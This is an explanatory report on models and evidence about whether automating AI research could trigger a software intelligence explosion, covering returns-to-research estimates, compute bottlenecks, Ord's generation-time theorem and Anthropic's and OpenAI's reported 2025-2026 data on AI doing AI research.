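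The 10,000-fold gap is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the model assumes that developers can reach full automation by scaling up and improving existing methods. If they need a new kind of system, the forecast could be badly wrong. But a critic can change the gap, the returns to research or the strength of the bottlenecks and see how much the forecast changes. AI companies could use their own records to measure two of those inputs, the returns to software research and the need for computing power in experiments.

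## Measuring the strength of the feedback loop, 2025 and 2026

AI companies have published few of those records, so outside researchers have estimated the returns to software research from published papers, staff numbers and benchmark scores. Most researchers use an extension of the equation that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips and crops.

### The research-production model

The standard model is

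dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29 percent unless more researchers join.

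Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is the fixed stock of computing power. Substituting this into the model gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The table shows how the percentage growth rate of A changes when r is above 1 and when it is below 1.

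| λ | β | r | p | Growth rate once A has risen 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | about 1.6 times the starting rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 0.63 times the starting rate |

Ord defines r as the exponent p, which makes it 1.1 rather than 1.2 in the first row, so values of r from different papers are not always comparable.

The returns to research effort, r, can also be read as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, r is efficiency's growth rate divided by labour's. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while research labour doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. This makes r much easier to estimate than λ or β separately. But the estimate comes from a period when people did the research, so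 applying it to an automated laboratory assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns.

### What researchers have estimated

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared the rate of recent software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in each area. They expected automation to make AI progress much faster, and treated whether progress would then keep accelerating as a separate question.

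Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI research, measuring research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two of these alongside earlier results, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and a 2024 study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

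| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill's interval for their third subfield is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration after full automation but is far from establishing it. It also suggests that the difficulty of finding new ideas has been growing much more slowly in AI software than in the economy as a whole.

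Chan and colleagues describe several ways these figures could be wrong. Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed, which distorts r if their numbers grew at a different rate. A larger problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when trained with a great deal of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. An estimate that credits all the progress to software will therefore overstate what r would be with hardware held fixed.

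Other errors could make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one brilliant one.

The published estimates mostly measure training efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little computing power a trained model needs to run. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both.

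### Computing power for experiments

The simple form of the model does not include experiments. A laboratory with ten million AI researchers might generate far more ideas than its computers could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest to experiments.

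In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer from changes in relative prices how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. Their answer depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow.

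More efficient software doesn't remove this obstacle by itself. Suppose a useful experiment must always be a hundredth the size of the company's best training run. If efficiency doubles, the company can do twice as much with its computers, but its best run is also effectively twice as large, so each experiment must be too. A company that could run 1,000 experiments a month could still run only 1,000. If experiments of the original size remained informative, it could run 2,000.

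Some evidence supports each possibility. Researchers can already predict the performance of large models by extrapolating from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and a company may not discover this until it has paid for the large test. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution inconclusive.

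A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but research managers make this trade-off every week.

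### Software and hardware together

The bottleneck would be less severe if AI also improved the hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network in which progress in one technology can speed up progress in another, so two feedback loops that would each slow down on their own can accelerate together.

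To take an invented example, let A be software efficiency and H the quality of hardware:

dA/dt = A^0.7 H^0.4

dH/dt = H^0.7 A^0.4

If hardware (H) stays fixed, software (A) grows with p = 0.7, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of hardware if software stays fixed. But if both start at the same level, they rise together, so H can be replaced with A in the first equation. This gives dA/dt = A^1.1, and the percentage growth rate rises. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues put the strengths of all the links in a matrix and show that growth accelerates in this way if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the loops' combined strength, is above 1.

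They also address tasks that resist automation. In a model that includes both software and hardware, they find that an explosion is possible in principle if automation spreads fast enough in both. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

Another feedback loop can run through revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is self-evidently already operating inside AI companies. It doesn't require national economic growth to change, because one company can buy more chips without much affecting their price. However, they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

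With these results, an eventual acceleration looks more likely than it does from the software figures alone. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because improved hardware has to be made in chip factories.

### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues first estimate how large a workforce automation could supply. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do research at the leading companies.

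This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. It also assumes the company would use all its capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers. But even a small share of that capacity would supply far more researchers than the company employs.

Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, and they base this mainly on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They consider the evidence mixed on whether limited computing power would prevent one.

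A shortage of data is a bigger problem in some fields than others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts. Much AI research can use this method too, because a program can test a change and measure the result. The method is often impractical in biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly laboratory work.

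For hard-to-automate tasks, Chan and colleagues rely on the theoretical result of Davidson and colleagues. They have no direct evidence on slow processes. The most important of these is the training run, which can take three months or more. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Ord argues that the time between model generations decisively affects the shape of any explosion.

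The paper's best-known figure is that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate this by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when software is roughly 370 times as efficient as at the start. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of about 17 months.

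The calculation leaves out limits on data and computing power and keeps r constant. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and so excludes any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. But today's pace also depends on a growing supply of computers, and the calculation assumes that growth would no longer be necessary.

If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times faster. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own remark that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts. With a lower λ and the same r, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. The table repeats their calculation with r held at 1.39.

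| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months |

So even someone who knew r exactly could be wrong about the speed by a factor of two.

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves some problems faster but adds surprisingly little ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he cites, the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If automated research follows the same pattern, λ would be low, and millions of copies would contribute much less than their number suggests. However, a company's research consists of many separate problems, and the copies could work on different ones.

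### What one index point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises when a company adopts a slightly more capable model, and whether the rise is large enough to keep the feedback loop going. They do not start by assuming full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks.

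Their calculation follows a small improvement around the loop:

1. Research effort rises by 1 percent. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency eventually rises by 1 percent too.
2. Across past models, a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for training goes with a rise of about 0.065 index points. They assume that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency has the same effect.
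3. To sustain the loop, the extra 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1 percent. A full index point must therefore raise it by about 15 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model of the feedback loop, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

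No company has published that measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

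That average could hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the latest gains would be about 19 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. They list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when the whole development process is counted. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the observed 9 percent would exceed it. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI has greatly increased the computing power it devotes to internal coding agents, and that would raise the threshold. A plausible change to either number could reverse the conclusion,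 so the calculation is more useful for tracking the loop than for drawing a firm conclusion about it.

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues deliberately chose a generous figure. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate and use it to show that the loop falls short even then. They also note that research needs computing power as well as labour, so a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research. They cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to research in proportion to its cost, a fourfold gain in staff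 productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per index point. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger, the bottom of Naam's range.

Naam also puts more weight on records of real research than on reported productivity. In OpenAI's internal data, models completed research tasks without help 80 percent of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggest the same models can handle tasks that would take a person several hours. He expects returns to keep diminishing at every step even if AI does all the research. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that full automation has arrived. It is weaker evidence about how strong the loop would be after full automation, since a model that needs frequent help can improve a great deal before it stops needing any.

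Later evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes a report on progress inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration, and it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The report depends on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it. If METR is right, the September calibrations may understate the strength of the feedback loop. But faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining, because AI could double the pace of research once without accelerating it further.

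Smith also describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This implies that β is above zero, but not that it exceeds λ.

An acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data or judgement. The software loop requires only the narrow abilities, so it could accelerate for some time before it had much effect on most of the economy. Narrow progress might later spread, for instance if an AI system found a way for models to learn from much less data.

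### More able or cheaper to run

In the standard model, a better AI researcher is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, he separates progress in "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

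A software intelligence explosion requires AI both to learn new tasks and to need less computing power for each one. If AI needs less computing power but learns few new tasks, the tasks left to humans hold research back, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much computing power as before, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more work. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more. Without more efficient AI, it can have at most 2,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks the AI learns.

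Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the annual growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the required twofold gain.

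Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. Each task left to people slows all the others, so reducing the share of such tasks has a large effect, and he calculates a capability return of 3.45.

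Both returns pass the test, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the ranges in the literature.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much research. His more robust finding is that efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of runs. At his baseline values, slowing efficiency progress enough to cut its return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

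The capability result may be less secure than it appears from these numbers. It depends on the assumption that METR's tasks resemble real AI research in how their lengths are distributed and how fast models master them. Naam reports that, in OpenAI's own research, its models could complete tasks of about the same length in July 2026 as over January to July as a whole. If that length has stopped growing, the capability return is close to zero. But a few months of data can't establish that it has, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved.

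Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It never reaches full automation, and it counts better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look easier than it may be, while the other two limitations could make it look harder.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never happens in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85 percent of runs in the fastest fifth.

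Much of the disagreement about this rate is about whether past gains depended on growing scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. An annual rate based on that smaller gain is 0.09, which would reduce Tadepalli's efficiency return to about 0.1. Another study led by Gundlach, based on the falling price of running openly available models, gives a rate of 1.17 and a return of about 1.4.

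The lowest figure might not describe a world with fixed hardware either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found mostly improvements that work at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find more. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish measurements of efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of today's progress depends on growing scale.

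## How fast the loop can turn and where it would stop, 2026

Even a correct estimate of the returns to research effort does not include how long each round of improvement takes. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, so any gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord argues that this assumption makes a finite-time singularity look easier to reach than it is.

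### Accelerating growth that stays finite

Ord first generalises the growth equation to dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. At that speed, a small rise dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

Growth has a singularity only if this total is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(A) = A log A, the earlier example of growth that accelerates but stays finite, the time needed to reach level A grows as log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit.

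This equation could describe a population of A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil proposed it in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the case is narrow, because some duplicated work or a shortage of new ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential rate or less. He would treat it as a footnote if improvement really were continuous.

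### Improvement in steps

Each round of AI improvement can take months or years, because a company has to finish a better chip or model before using it to build the next one. Audio feedback also grows in rounds, but when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each round takes only about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to travel between them.

Let Aₙ be capability after n trips round the loop. The stepped version of the growth equation is

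Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

With f(A) = A² and a starting capability of 1, the first five loops raise capability to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version reaches infinity at t = 1, but the stepped version never does, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. To reach infinity by a given date, it would have to complete infinitely many loops before then.

Ord calls the length of the nth loop its generation time, Tₙ. If ΔAₙ is the gain from each loop, his theorem is:

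A has a finite-time singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For intelligence to grow without limit in a finite time, infinitely many loops must fit into that time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite level. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on fail it because their sum grows without limit. A laboratory on this second schedule would finish about 12,000 loops in ten years, and each loop would by then take less than 45 minutes, but the laboratory would still have completed only finitely many loops by any date.

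Solomonoff's argument, in its simple four-year form, passes the test because each loop takes half as long as the one before. Shrinking doubling times are not enough to pass. In the example with f(A) = A², the doubling time falls from one loop to less than a tenth of a loop by the fifth round, while the generation time stays the same.

If generation times shrink too slowly, larger gains per loop can't produce a singularity. Ord compares two invented processes. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds 1/n to A. If both start at 1, the first process produces a 620-digit number after four loops, at about t = 2.1, but never has a singularity. The second has reached only about 3.1 by then, but goes to infinity at about t = 101. Anyone living through the first few loops would consider the first process far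 more explosive, so whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how much difference it would make in practice.

### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. Ord expects such quick gains to run out unless the model improves too.

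Suppose the first loop takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, but no loop can take less than three months. Capability starts at 1 and doubles with each loop.

| Month | Length of the loop just finished | Capability | Capability if every loop took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 6 months | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 3 months | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 3 months | 16 | 4 |
| 36 | 3 months | 256 | 8 |
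| 60 | 3 months | 65,536 | 32 |

Without the floor, capability would become infinite at month 24. With the floor, growth accelerates for a year and a half and then settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. After five years, capability is still about 2,000 times higher than it would have been with yearly loops.

Growth settles at a steady rate here only because every loop has the same proportional effect. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear, and if the proportional gains kept getting larger, the growth rate would keep rising.

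*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), which starts from Chan and colleagues' model, analyses a case of this last kind. It adds a fixed delay to the standard research model, so that today's research workforce depends on the AI of some months ago. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. But with a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient would then be a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but allows almost any finite speed, unless something also limits the gain from each loop.

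*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a stricter limit for small improvements. It defines a reproduction number, R, that compares how much a gain in AI capability helps later research with how quickly that research gets harder. Small gains compound if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If R is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain can at most double every six months, however much money or computing power a company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

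### How long a generation takes now

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and later training on tasks with checkable answers. Publicly available figures are rough. Forethought's March 2025 research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that training a leading model took about three months and that frontier models came one to two years apart.

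New versions of AI models now appear more often. The newsletter post *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. But a company can update a model without training a new one from scratch, so we can't tell from release dates alone whether the slowest loop has become shorter.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). This growth conflicts with the theorem's first condition, but it reflects companies' choices so far, and a company that cared more about speed could train for less time.

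Forethought argues that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not block it. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought's rough central guess is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Using one more doubling to shorten training raises this to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

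The delay matters more if full automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. In the note's simple model of this case, software efficiency reaches infinity after the following number of months.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
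| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Comparing the columns is more useful than looking at the dates, since nobody expects the infinity to occur. Both approaches to retraining assume that training can keep getting faster, which requires splitting the work among many chips, but Ord expects training time to hit a minimum. Forethought would reply that some improvements don't need retraining. Better tools, or ways to run an existing model more cheaply, can help research almost immediately. Li and colleagues likewise warn that their result about delays doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback loop.

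### Phases and ceilings

Ord's most plausible trajectory extends the example with the three-month floor. He divides it into four phases, numbered from zero:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate climbs.
2. The generation time reaches its floor, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
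3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The last two phases together form a logistic curve, given by an equation such as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is at 1 percent of K, the percentage growth rate is still 99 percent of its maximum, and it falls to half only when A reaches K/2. Steady exponential growth would therefore give little warning that only a few doublings remained before the ceiling.

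Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unfair game.
- Resources may run short. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same computers.
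- Training data may lack the information some skills require, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- Progress may stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

The first two overlap with limits that Genewein and colleagues describe for any superintelligence. The others depend on where developers begin, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a perfectly rational mind. Some of these limits might also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress can die out as one approach to AI nears its limits, but a scientific advance can move those limits and restart that progress.

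People could also slow the loop by assigning AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculate that, without a deployment delay, moving a constant share of them only postpones the singularity. For growth to be exponential instead, the share moved would have to keep rising. At Chan and colleagues' central values, it would be 47 percent once capability had risen tenfold and 85 percent after a thousandfold rise.

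In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. His theorem doesn't prove this, because an explosion could stay finite and still compress many years of progress into one.

### When only the measure goes to infinity

Capability has no agreed unit, and some units can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures. Suppose a system attempts one task an hour:

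| Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column has a singularity, while the left-hand column only reaches 100 percent. A system could reach 100 percent on a narrow set of tasks and remain incompetent at everything else. Ord compares this singularity to one in the early mathematics of black holes, where a quantity became infinite at the event horizon only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen.

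He argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR tests, however long the task, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original thinking. Unlimited computing efficiency might not be enough for general ability either, because today's training methods work best where a program can check the answer.

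A change of scale can also make accelerating growth look steady. If A grows as e raised to the power eᵗ, its growth is super-exponential, but log A grows only exponentially. Researchers therefore have to choose between a measure and its logarithm before they can say that progress is super-exponential. They don't have to make that choice to define a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date.

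### What early measurements can reveal

Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times higher, yet it never becomes infinite if the pattern continues. Ord stresses that no finite amount of data can establish which kind of growth is under way, since weak returns could later become strong, or strong returns weak. The estimates of r have the same limit. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion only over the range of capability that researchers have measured.

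Burtsev adds that rapid progress may come from more money and computing power, and that a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary. One company's records could also be misleading. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.8, and each also gains from the other's discoveries with a strength of 0.4. Neither could sustain the process alone, but their combined R is 1.2.

Even telling accelerating progress from steady progress takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement the moment it arrives and knows what pattern of acceleration to look for. They use a version of the standard model in which improvements arrive at random intervals and research has no deployment delay. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs eight or nine of them to tell whether progress is accelerating with a 5 percent error rate. At Chan and colleagues'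 central values, the expected time to the singularity is about 19 months at the start and less than two months after the ninth doubling. If each improvement adds only 1 percent to capability, the same observer could tell with about 60 percent of the expected time left. Real observers have less information, because companies release models only occasionally and keep many improvements secret.

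## What AI systems have done in AI research so far, 2025 and 2026

AI companies automate their research mostly in private, so most of the evidence about it comes from them. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its figures show that its Claude AI models now do a large share of the company's research work. The effect on the pace of progress is smaller and harder to measure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

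By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

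The share of code doesn't show who planned the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

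Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The models might overrate Claude's contribution, or staff might have written more about their agents in August than in February. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably too large for such errors to explain fully, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

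Anthropic also gives each new model the same programming test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the test doesn't show how much faster real training could become.

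OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

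### Research without a fixed answer

In Anthropic's programming test, people choose the goal and a program measures the result. The company came closer to ordinary research in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their score was the share of a performance gap they closed, where 0 percent meant matching the weak supervisor and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers.

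Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent using about $18,000 of computing power. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Another Anthropic experiment tested models' judgement. Staff identified 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

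At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates hold generally, more than two-thirds of these researchers' choices would have to be poor for a model to outdo them overall. The improvement between models is therefore more informative than the 64 percent figure.

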